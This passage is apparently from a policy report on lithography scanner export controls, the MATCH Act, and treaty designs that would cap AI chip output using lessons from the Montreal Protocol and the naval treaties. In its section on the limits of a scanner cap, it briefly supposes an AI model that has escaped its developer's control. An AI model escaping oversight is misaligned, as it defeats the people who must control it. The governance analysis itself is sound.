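The United States claims authority over machines built in Veldhoven because they contain American parts or depend on American technology. American parts must normally make up a minimum share of the machine, but in November 2023 a US rule dropped that minimum for certain immersion scanners going to advanced fabs, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. ASML then needed American licences for two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the first Dutch order had left out. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained authority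 over their export by adopting the American policy. It added both models to its own list, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would use the same method on a much larger scale. It would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If an ally failed to do so, the United States would control its exports directly. These controls would apply to equipment with any American content, or with even a single chip presumably made with American technology. The bill covers every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay, and expires after five years. As introduced, it also required officials to refuse all licences for servicing equipment in advanced Chinese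 fabs.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed it and two other chip bills, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. His approval was the last one needed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing clause, replacing a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission.

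The Dutch government objects strongly. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the act could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that if Congress passes the act, he plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it. The two governments therefore agree on keeping EUV scanners from China but disagree about who decides on ASML's other business there.

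### What China obtained despite the controls

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that an EUV scanner might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped a scanner there, nor any part specially designed for one. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML argues that nobody could move one unnoticed or run it without the company's knowledge. Bloomberg broke the story, but according to Gore-Langton, US officials declined to show it any evidence. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's report and so doesn't confirm it.

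ASML's argument is convincing for a new machine in a working fab but weaker for an old, disassembled one. The builders of the Chinese prototype in Shenzhen reportedly used parts from older ASML scanners, which they could have bought from other owners without ASML shipping anything. The American officials may have seen signs of that prototype and mistaken it for an ASML machine. Inspectors should therefore pay particular attention to the few dozen scanners sold before 2018, whose owners have the least reason to keep them.

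Chinese companies bought many DUV machines before the export rules tightened. ASML's quarterly results show that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 per cent in early 2023 to 46 per cent in the third quarter, when the first Dutch order took effect. It stayed close to half until the second order in September 2024, then fell to 27 per cent. Stockpiling was only part of the reason. ASML said it had previously filled fewer than half of its Chinese orders and could catch up when other customers postponed theirs. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese memory makers have since bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, which makes a ban on new sales less effective.

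A longer notice period gives buyers more time to stockpile. The first Dutch order took effect two months after publication and nearly six months after the minister's letter. The second took effect the day after publication. The MATCH Act would allow up to 240 days, long enough for ASML to build about 85 immersion scanners at its present rate, though only some would go to China. The Act would grant the last 90 of those days only if officials reported what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

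Export law is least effective at controlling people. The Dutch order covers technical knowledge as well as machines, so an engineer who sends drawings to China without a licence breaks the law, but the order can't remove what the engineer remembers. In 2018 an American court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets, and former ASML engineers later helped to build the Shenzhen prototype. Governments could agree by treaty to restrict such job moves, but a ban would be hard to justify to the engineers and harder to enforce abroad.

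### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls worked is that SMIC's densest process in 2026 still falls short of the 5 nm chips TSMC began selling in 2020. Chinese customers ordered an EUV scanner in 2018 and would presumably have bought more, since they bought almost every DUV machine they could get. Huawei's small output of AI compute is weaker evidence, because Huawei also lost access to TSMC's fabs and to foreign memory.

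ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). His argument is sound, although he has an obvious commercial reason to make it. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an unproven local scanner, and a local maker can't improve its scanners without customers. The timing also supports his argument. Reuters traced the effort behind China's EUV prototype back six years from late 2025, to about the time the Dutch licence lapsed.

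China wanted its own scanners long before the controls. SMEE started in 2002, and the state was already paying for EUV research in the following decade, so the controls added money and customers to an existing programme. For EUV, they appear to have delayed China much more than they have sped it up so far. Seven years of denial have set China back at least one full generation of chips, and its own scanner is still far from production. The balance could reverse in the 2030s if that scanner works. For DUV, the controls came late, left out useful machines and gave buyers time to stock up. They probably slowed China only slightly while encouraging the local makers that began producing immersion scanners in 2026.

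### Withholding service as a sanction

A ban on servicing affects machines already in a fab, which a ban on new sales does not. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the yields of Chinese DUV fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months. EUV scanners need more maintenance and would probably lose output sooner. The US House of Representatives drafted a definition of servicing that a treaty could use almost unchanged. It covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote help and advice on good maintenance practice.

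Suppliers can apply this sanction in steps and, at least in the first months, reverse it. They could first stop the software upgrades that make scanners faster, then recall their engineers, and later cut off parts. The change negotiators made to the MATCH Act helps because a government that lets ASML service a fab under licence can threaten to stop the service, while a government that has already banned all service cannot make that threat.

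Withholding service as a sanction would cut a fab's output of phone and car chips along with AI chips. Suppliers could accept this in China, but withholding service from TSMC would hurt nearly every country that buys electronics, so Taiwan would be unlikely to believe the threat. ASML's engineers also likely know more than any other outsiders about what a fab's scanners are doing, so recalling them would leave inspectors with less information just when they suspected a violation.

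Using the sanction would also cost ASML money. Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+. The revenue figure probably includes lost machine sales, because service and upgrades worldwide made up only a quarter of ASML's sales in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Demand from other customers would replace some of those sales while the AI boom lasts, but probably not the service income.

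### Why a treaty needs China's consent

A policy of denial places no obligations on China, which remains free to build its own EUV scanner, make as many AI chips as it can with DUV, and refuse all inspections. The policy's main advantage is that the supplying states can maintain it without China's agreement, but they can only guess at the results. A treaty could limit Chinese DUV production and allow inspections, but only if China prefers the deal to continuing without one.

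The conversion ratio gives a rough idea of how many scanners such a deal would have to offer. One EUV scanner can supply nearly half a million H100-equivalents a year, so fewer than two could match Huawei's entire 2026 output of about 880,000. Matching Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 12 to 18 million, would take about 25 to 37. China would need more scanners at first, because its engineers have no experience of running them in production. If the optimistic case is right, the number of scanners needed to win China's consent will rise more than tenfold between 2026 and 2030. Chinese negotiators can read the same forecasts, so they would probably ask for the 2030 number now.

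### What each government would want

The Netherlands is the supplier most likely to agree. Schreinemacher argued in her letter that controls work best when many states adopt them, and Sjoerdsma complains that Washington wants to impose rules on the Dutch, which a treaty with a Dutch vote would avoid. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*), but neither he nor Sjoerdsma has objected to withholding EUV. A cap on ASML's total output would be harder for the Dutch to accept, because EUV machines bring in more than a third of the company's sales and preserving technological leadership is one of the government's three aims. They would want compensation, or a quota high enough to keep ASML and its suppliers busy.

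Germany has said less. Sjoerdsma counts it among the countries working with him against the American bill, and the German MEP Bernd Lange has warned, according to IO+, that selective American enforcement could erode European trust. Germany rarely has to decide on exports of Zeiss's mirrors, because the Dutch and EU rules define an export as goods leaving the EU, and the mirrors only travel to ASML in Veldhoven. Under a treaty, Germany would have to promise that Zeiss and Trumpf would not supply a rival scanner maker elsewhere. That promise would cost little while ASML keeps buying. A cap on scanners would cost more, and Germany would probably ask for the same compensation as the Dutch.

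The United States wants to stay ahead. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the aim as denying adversaries tools they cannot build themselves. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* adds the aim of a level playing field for American firms, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes the concern that foreign suppliers gain sales when only American companies face controls. European governments can therefore reasonably suspect that security is not the only American motive.

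American policy is also divided. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) notes that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China while Congress was tightening controls. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the subject when he met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that if the act passes, no later administration could reverse the controls alone. A president who wanted to offer China scanners before the end of 2031 would then have to ask Congress to change the law and also win the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

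Japan has followed American policy on chip equipment more quietly than the Netherlands. Its controls took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 kinds of equipment, and its trade minister at the time said they were not aimed at any particular country. Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron would lose Chinese sales under the MATCH Act. Japan would probably join a treaty that the United States supported, but its government is funding the chipmaker Rapidus. A freeze at today's numbers would end the company's chances of success, so Japan would insist on room to grow.

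Taiwan has the most scanners, but few states recognise it, and China would object to its signing as a state. Taiwan could instead accept fab inspections in the way it accepts nuclear ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected its nuclear material for decades under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. Taiwan already supports denying exports, and put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist in 2025. It would be much more reluctant to limit TSMC, because many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips helps protect them from invasion.

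South Korea would resist any early freeze, because memory is scarce and Samsung and SK Hynix are both expanding. But it would gain from a treaty that made the rules for their Chinese fabs predictable. Both companies make large amounts of memory in China, and the MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned fabs there but not new ones. In 2021, American objections threatened SK Hynix's plan to bring EUV scanners to its Chinese fab, so Seoul knows that its own companies can be denied tools.

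China demands an end to the controls. Chow reports that Liu Chang, its embassy spokesman in Washington, said the United States should "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. These statements show that China wants access and a say in the rules, but not that it wants limits on its own compute. China has long refused to negotiate nuclear reductions while the American and Russian arsenals are far larger than its own, and it could make the same argument about chips.

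### Offering monitored access in return for limits

In one possible bargain, China would accept a ceiling on its AI compute and let inspectors into its advanced fabs in return for scanners or chips from the suppliers. China would give up the freedom to expand DUV production of AI chips, and the suppliers would probably also ask it to halt its own EUV programme. Thirty scanners would cost about €7 billion and make up roughly a third of the Low-NA machines ASML plans to build in 2027.

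China might refuse to join the treaty because it would depend on foreign governments and suppliers that could change their minds. The Dutch government revoked part of a licence within months of taking the power to do so, and the United States has repeatedly changed its policy on Nvidia's chips. If China stopped its own EUV programme and the suppliers then withheld service, it would have lost years of development. It would therefore probably insist on keeping a research programme, which the suppliers could hardly distinguish from preparation for leaving the treaty.

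The suppliers have a reason to refuse that applies only to scanners. Engineers in China could study a working scanner, including the Zeiss mirrors inside it. Putting the machines in a foreign-owned and foreign-run fab in China could reduce this risk, and the MATCH Act already treats such fabs differently. However, the Chinese government could still seize the fab.

Finished chips would be a safer offer. The buyer would learn little from them about how to make more, and they lose value within a few years, so China would have a continuing reason to comply. The suppliers could also stop deliveries sooner than they could disable a fab. Matching the optimistic forecast for Huawei in 2030 would take about 2.4 to 3.6 million Rubin processors a year.

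Chips would have to stay where the treaty put them, and the two sides disagree about tracking. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips, possibly by having each chip answer a signal. The US chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the only evidence is Foster's account, though Nvidia had little to gain from telling him this. China is harder to convince. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in chips sold there. Chinese officials would probably want their own experts to examine the tracking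 system, and perhaps to help design it.

The United States has already weakened this bargain by licensing H200 sales without asking for limits on compute. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That would make access to advanced chips more valuable to China but harder for an American president to grant.

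### Limiting every party's fabs

The alternative is for all parties to accept limits on their own fabs, with no transfer of scanners or chips. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would give up much of their planned growth, the Netherlands and Germany would give up sales, and China would stop expanding its DUV fabs. American senators might find this easier to accept because nobody would have to hand technology to a rival.

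A simple freeze would be unacceptable to China, which has no production EUV scanners while the other parties have about 360. Limiting everyone to the same percentage growth would be little better for China. Nvidia makes 26 times as much AI compute as Huawei in 2026, and equal growth would preserve that ratio. Without that limit, Huawei might increase its output 14- to 20-fold by 2030. The other parties would be just as unwilling to freeze their EUV scanners without restricting DUV, because Huawei would then catch up faster.

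A ceiling between these positions could suit both sides. Suppose the parties held EUV production at 44 million H100-equivalents a year, the estimate for a frozen stock of 360 scanners, and allowed China 10 million. China would face a ratio of about four to one instead of 26 to one, and the other parties would know that it could not narrow the gap further while the treaty lasted. Each side would still have reasons to refuse. China might believe it could do better after 2030, and American AI companies would have to accept a fixed supply of chips after planning for several times as much.

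In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smallest share partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The limits held for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China could likewise leave an agreement if it considered its ratio humiliating, and it would still have its chip industry intact.

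The United States and China have perhaps a one in ten chance of concluding either bargain by the end of 2028, because Congress is about to tighten export controls and China is spending heavily to escape them. A serious accident that frightened both governments could change this quickly. They would then be limiting compute for their own safety, and would care less about the size of each side's share than about whether the other side was keeping to its limit.

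## Writing the rule: what to limit, in what unit and for how long

Any agreement between governments has to limit something inspectors can count. The best choice is probably a ceiling on the AI chips that fabs make each year, checked against a register of scanners. A ceiling on scanners would be simpler, but after five years the same number of scanners could supply about seven times as much AI compute a year, and much of the cost would fall on makers of phones and computers. Neither rule could stop a training run on chips that already exist.

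### What earlier drafts say about chipmaking tools

Early proposals for AI treaties would limit computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, took some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the United States, China and other countries with advanced fabs would create an agency to oversee AI computation. The agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed EUV lithography among the steps in the chip supply chain that a few actors dominate. They argued that governments could use this concentration to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems developers build and when.

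Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Only two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, and only those two would cap chip production. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

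MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². A technical body would track every new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Parties could normally sell AI chips to each other, but any transfer of equipment for making them, even between parties, would need the consent of the whole council.

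The rule on equipment would work badly for EUV scanners. The draft leaves parties free to sell each other equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but a scanner that prints phone chips can print AI chips as soon as the fab changes the masks. If every EUV scanner counts as AI equipment, the United States and China can each veto any sale, including ASML's sales to TSMC in Taiwan. China could then halt TSMC's growth without giving up anything. The parties would do better to agree in advance on how many scanners can be delivered, so that they don't have to negotiate each delivery separately.

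### Four designs

A treaty could use scanners in four ways, and could combine them.

| Design | What it controls | How soon it acts | Cost to makers of other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of scanners with no limit | Nothing, but it gives the parties a shared count | Within months | Almost none |
| Ceiling on scanners shipped | Growth in capacity for all advanced chips | One to several years | High for phones and computers, low for most car chips |
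| Ceiling on AI chip output | New AI compute | About half a year | Little, and it frees scanner time for them |
| Reviews triggered by scanner supply | The date of the next negotiation | When supply passes a set level | Less certainty when planning new fabs |

A register would list each scanner's serial number, model, numerical aperture, owner and location, and whether it still prints wafers. Fewer than ten chipmakers own nearly all of the scanners, so the parties could easily complete the list within 120 days, the time MIRI's draft allows for a much harder register of AI chips.

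The main danger of a register is that states would see it as a step towards quotas and buy more scanners while they could. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem by basing its first limits on what each party had made and used in 1986, so nobody could gain by producing more after the talks ended. A scanner register could likewise state that any later quota will depend on holdings at a date already past.

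A ceiling on shipments is the easiest limit to enforce, because ASML makes every scanner and the Dutch government already licenses its exports. But it acts slowly. Suppose ASML could ship only 44 Low-NA scanners a year from 2028, as many as it sold in 2025, instead of the 110 a year on the middle path. At the end of 2031 its customers would have 621 scanners, 30 per cent fewer than the 885 they would have had without the ceiling.

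Most of that loss could fall on other chips. If AI took 60 per cent of the 885 scanners, that would be 531, leaving 354 for everything else. If AI companies outbid other customers and kept all 531 under the ceiling, everyone else would have only 90. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers would become more expensive. Car makers would suffer less because most car chips are made with older processes that don't use EUV, though driver-assistance processors and the newest memory are often made with it.

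A ceiling on AI chip output avoids this, because it restricts only the chips the treaty is about. A wafer spends several months in the fab, and packaging and testing take some weeks more, so a lower ceiling would reduce deliveries after about half a year. The ceiling would also cover the AI chips that SMIC makes with DUV, which a limit on EUV scanners leaves out. Phone makers would gain scanner time that AI companies could no longer buy, but they might lose a little in the long run, because AI customers help pay for each new manufacturing process.

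AI chips are hard to define. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors could recognise one by its large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But half of the AI processors Huawei is making in 2026 use slower memory, so a definition that depended on HBM would miss them. Designers can get around a threshold for computing power per chip by staying just below it. The parties could instead add up the computing power of all processors sold for data centres, however little each one has.

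Triggered reviews would suit a treaty whose drafters don't know how fast supply will grow. The parties could agree to meet whenever the number of scanners in use had risen by a quarter since the last review. Starting from 360 machines at the end of 2026, the middle path would lead to reviews in January 2028, January 2029, spring 2030 and December 2031. If demand slumped and ASML sold only 50 scanners a year, the first two reviews would come in autumn 2028 and early 2031. The parties could use ASML's order book to predict each review a year or more ahead. But a count of scanners doesn't capture improvements in the chips they print, so the treaty would also need a trigger based on AI compute per scanner. Holding a review wouldn't by itself limit anything, since any party could attend and refuse to change the rule.

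### A ceiling of 40 gigawatts, tested after five years

ASML's customers should have about 400 scanners by the middle of 2027. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt (GW), a year's work by all of them could supply at most

400 ÷ 3.5 = 114 GW

of AI systems, and only if they printed nothing else. Because the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from two to six, the maximum could be anywhere from 67 to 200 GW.

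A ceiling of 40 GW of new AI chips a year would be well below the bottom of that range. Printing those chips would take 140 scanners and leave 260 for other chips. If AI's share of scanner time, about a fifth in 2026, keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, AI companies would probably reach the ceiling in 2028. They would object to it. According to Patel, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 GW a year by 2030 for his company alone.

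The register provides a rough check on the ceiling. At Patel's rate of 591,000 exposures per scanner, 400 scanners make 236 million exposures a year, and producing 40 GW of AI chips takes 80 million of them. Fabs would have to account for the other 156 million with wafers of other products, such as phone processors and ordinary memory. An error of 1 per cent in the total could hide 2.4 million exposures, enough for 1.2 GW of AI chips or about two million H100-equivalents, which is more than twice Huawei's output in 2026. The check could therefore expose a large state that secretly doubled its production, but it could easily miss enough chips for a large training run.

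To test the ceiling, we suppose that the number of scanners stays at 400 for five years. Upgrades and replacements make the scanners 8 per cent faster each year, and AI compute per exposure grows by 38 per cent a year, the rates estimated through 2031. For simplicity, we assume that a gigawatt of AI chips still takes two million exposures, so all the improvement in chips appears as more computing per watt.

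| | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in use | 400 | 400 |
| Scanners per gigawatt | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Most AI chips they could make in a year | 114 GW | 168 GW |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 194 million | 1.4 billion |
| Ceiling | 40 GW | 40 GW |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 68 million | 340 million |
| Scanners needed to reach the ceiling | 140 | 95 |

By 2032 the ceiling would allow five times as much new AI compute per year, even though no party had broken or amended it. A treaty that limited only the number of scanners would have done worse, because the compute that 400 machines could supply would have risen more than sevenfold.

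Fabs would also have had more to gain by breaking the limit as time went on. In 2027, fabs that used every scanner for AI could make nearly three times the limit. In 2032, they could make over four times the limit with the same 400 machines. If ASML had followed the middle path instead, they would have about 940 machines and could make ten times the limit.

### Correcting the limit as machines and chips improve

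A ceiling on scanners needs a way to weight them. Each machine could count in proportion to the exposures it can make in a year, with High-NA scanners starting at twice the weight of Low-NA ones. The 400 machines in the example would then count as 588 by 2032, and their owners would have to retire 128 average machines to bring the count back to 400. This would hold the maximum at 114 GW but would not correct for better chips, which account for most of the change.

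The only ways to offset improvements in chips are to keep lowering the ceiling or to set it in a unit that already includes those improvements. The next table shows what each unit would require under the same assumptions. The middle column keeps the AI compute that fabs may add each year constant, and the last column lets it grow by 20 per cent a year.

| Unit of the limit | Limit after five years, constant compute | Limit after five years, 20 per cent growth |
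|---|---|---|
| 400 scanners | 54 | 135 |
| 400 weighted scanners | 80 | 199 |
| 40 GW of AI chips | 8 GW | 20 GW |
| 68 million H100-equivalents | 68 million | 169 million |

A scanner ceiling can slow the growth of AI compute but can't realistically hold it steady, because no government would agree to scrap 346 of its chipmakers' 400 scanners when most of them print chips for other purposes. A limit in H100-equivalents is much easier to accept, because the limit stays the same or rises and chipmakers can keep their machines. A limit in gigawatts is easier to check from outside a data centre, but it would have to fall by 28 per cent a year to keep compute constant.

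H100-equivalents also don't count the gains from better algorithms or lower-precision arithmetic. The latter is true even in MIRI's draft, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for training falls threefold each year. To offset that, the parties would have to cut 68 million H100-equivalents to about 280,000 in five years, which is less than one scanner can supply in a year today. No ceiling on chips can fall that fast, which is why MIRI would also ban much AI research.

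The interval between revisions matters as much as the unit. If a limit in gigawatts goes unrevised, the AI compute that fabs may add each year grows by 38 per cent in one year, 3.6-fold in four and 13-fold in eight. Governments can't hold a full negotiation every year, so they would have to settle the target in advance and let a technical panel apply it. The panel could measure the conversion ratio from fab records and calculate the new ceiling with a formula. Governments would still have to renegotiate how fast compute should grow and how much of it each state may make, and decide how to treat any machine or material that the original text doesn't cover.

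### How the Montreal Protocol changed its own limits

The Montreal Protocol is the best model for this kind of revision. Its first target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Perhaps two dozen companies made most of the world's supply, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. In 1987 the parties planned to halve production by the end of the century. Two rounds of changes then required industrialised countries to cut production to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and for supplying poorer countries.

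A clause on adjustments let the parties move that fast. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as later amended, requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years with help from expert panels. The parties can then tighten the limits by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

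The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure works about as quickly as its text provides. The parties agreed on their first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The adjustments in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997) took just under nine months to take effect. An amendment from the same meeting, which states had to ratify, took more than two years.

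The protocol also weights each chemical in proportion to the damage it does to ozone, much as a scanner treaty would need to weight different scanners. The parties can change these weights by the same quick procedure. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* in 1995 lowered the weight of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 without anyone having to ratify a new treaty. The parties to a scanner treaty could revise the weight of High-NA in the same way once Intel or TSMC had supplied better data.

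Other clauses of the protocol would work for scanners almost unchanged. Some states could count chemical plants already under contract when the protocol was signed, if they finished them by the end of 1990. Chipmakers with scanners on order would want the same treatment. The protocol also lets states transfer part of their production allowances to each other if the total stays the same. Under a similar rule for scanners, a state with too few fabs to use its share could sell it. Poorer countries got later deadlines and money from a common fund, and a similar arrangement could help states that have no EUV scanners yet and would otherwise have little reason to join.

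The comparison has limits. DuPont and its competitors could sell substitutes for CFCs, so the treaty didn't destroy their business, whereas ASML has nothing to sell in place of scanners. The ozone treaty also aimed at zero, so arguments about shares were temporary. A two-thirds vote is hard to imagine for AI compute, because the United States and China would each insist on a veto, which MIRI's draft gives them, and either could then block a correction it disliked. An automatic formula avoids this problem, because a party that wants to stop a correction has to persuade the others to change the formula.

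Substitutes caused a different problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The parties didn't agree to limit them until 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, because the adjustment procedure doesn't cover new substances.

### How rivalry moved from battleships to cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had the same weakness, and the gap appeared much sooner. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan to 315,000 tons, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). With a few exceptions, the parties could start no new capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, but the new ship could not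 exceed 35,000 tons.

According to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons each but didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies responded by building cruisers right up to the permitted weight. A conference in 1927 failed partly because Britain wanted to keep its lead in cruisers, and the powers agreed on limits only in 1930, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. That year's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936.

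The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, and the naval powers took eight years to close that gap. A treaty that limited only EUV scanners would leave a similar gap, because chipmakers can also make AI chips with DUV multi-patterning. If the treaty began in 2027 and the gap took as long to close, DUV would remain unlimited until 2035. Under a tight cap on EUV, DUV could supply a tenth of the world's new AI compute by 2030 to 2032. The treaty should therefore cover AI chips made with DUV from the start, even though that would make it harder for China to accept.

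Limits can also push effort into better technology. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended modernising battleships and spending more on long-range submarines and aircraft carriers, partly to make up for Pacific bases that the treaty didn't allow the US to strengthen. AI companies that could buy only a fixed number of chips would similarly have more reason to improve their algorithms.

The naval drafters handled some problems well. They defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea but without fuel, so navies that sailed long distances were not penalized for carrying more fuel. A scanner's rated speed needs an equally careful definition, because the speed depends on the dose of light. The drafters also anticipated upgrades. With a few exceptions, navies could rebuild old battleships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons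 to each. A treaty that weights scanners could include a similar clause for software packages that make existing machines faster.

Historians generally agree that the naval limits reduced military spending and improved relations for a time, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, although the navies kept competing. The treaty provided for a conference on new technology after eight years. That interval was reasonable for battleships that served for 20 years, but AI chips would go through several generations in eight years.

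### Why the limit can't stop a training run

A limit on scanners affects AI developers only after a long delay. A new scanner takes months to install, its first wafers take months to become chips, and the chips then need a data centre. If ASML stopped all shipments in mid-2027, its customers would have 400 scanners a year later instead of 500. That could cut the output of advanced chips by at most a fifth, and AI companies could avoid the loss by outbidding phone makers. The 400 scanners would also keep printing new AI chips for years.

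A ceiling on chip output acts sooner but leaves existing chips in use. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, its limit for a training run. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours, and could finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Several companies already have that many chips. A government alarmed by a training run would have to cut off the developer's electricity or order it to stop, because stopping deliveries from Veldhoven would not affect the run.

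MIRI argues that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number, not their share of the total. It is replying to the claim that a treaty can ignore existing chips because new ones will soon far outnumber them. MIRI's argument is convincing for training runs, because a developer needs a certain number of chips for a run, however many its rivals have.

For the same reason, a limit on scanners can't address misuse of existing models, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. It also can't protect against a model that has escaped its developer's control, a model trained in secret on chips bought before the treaty, or sudden advances in algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold. AI systems that did most AI research could produce several such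 advances on existing chips before a cap on scanners had any effect.

The limit would help with the risks that grow with the amount of compute. The number of AI agents that can work at once would grow more slowly, so they could not replace human workers or take over military tasks as quickly. The limit would also restrict how much training runs could grow, though better algorithms would offset part of this.

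Because scanners are supplied slowly, a state that breaks the treaty can't quickly expand its chip industry by buying more of them. MIRI estimates that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild both. A limit on new scanners alone gives much less protection, because a state with 100 scanners could switch them all to making AI chips within months.

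### Terms for the first five years

A first treaty could combine all four designs. The figures below come from the worked example, and negotiators would have to replace them with their own.

1. The parties register every EUV scanner within 120 days, including any that ASML didn't make, and update the register every 90 days.
2. Their fabs may make AI chips worth 68 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 20 per cent more in each later year, whether they use EUV or DUV.
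3. A technical panel recalculates the weights and the conversion ratio every year, and its figures take effect after six months without a vote.
4. ASML may ship as many scanners as it can sell until the registered machines could make five times the permitted number of AI chips. The parties then meet to decide on a shipping limit.
5. The treaty lasts five years and then continues unless a party gives two years' notice.

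On the middle path, the registered scanners would reach five times the ceiling in late 2028. The parties would then have to weigh the needs of phone and computer makers against the risk of somebody diverting spare capacity to AI. They should agree beforehand on what happens if that meeting fails. If shipments continued, states with growing chip industries would have no reason to compromise. If all shipments stopped, a state that wanted to hurt TSMC or Samsung could do so by refusing every proposal. Limiting ASML to the previous year's number of scanners would give both sides less to gain from blocking a deal.

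## Verifying the rule: from scanner records to chips

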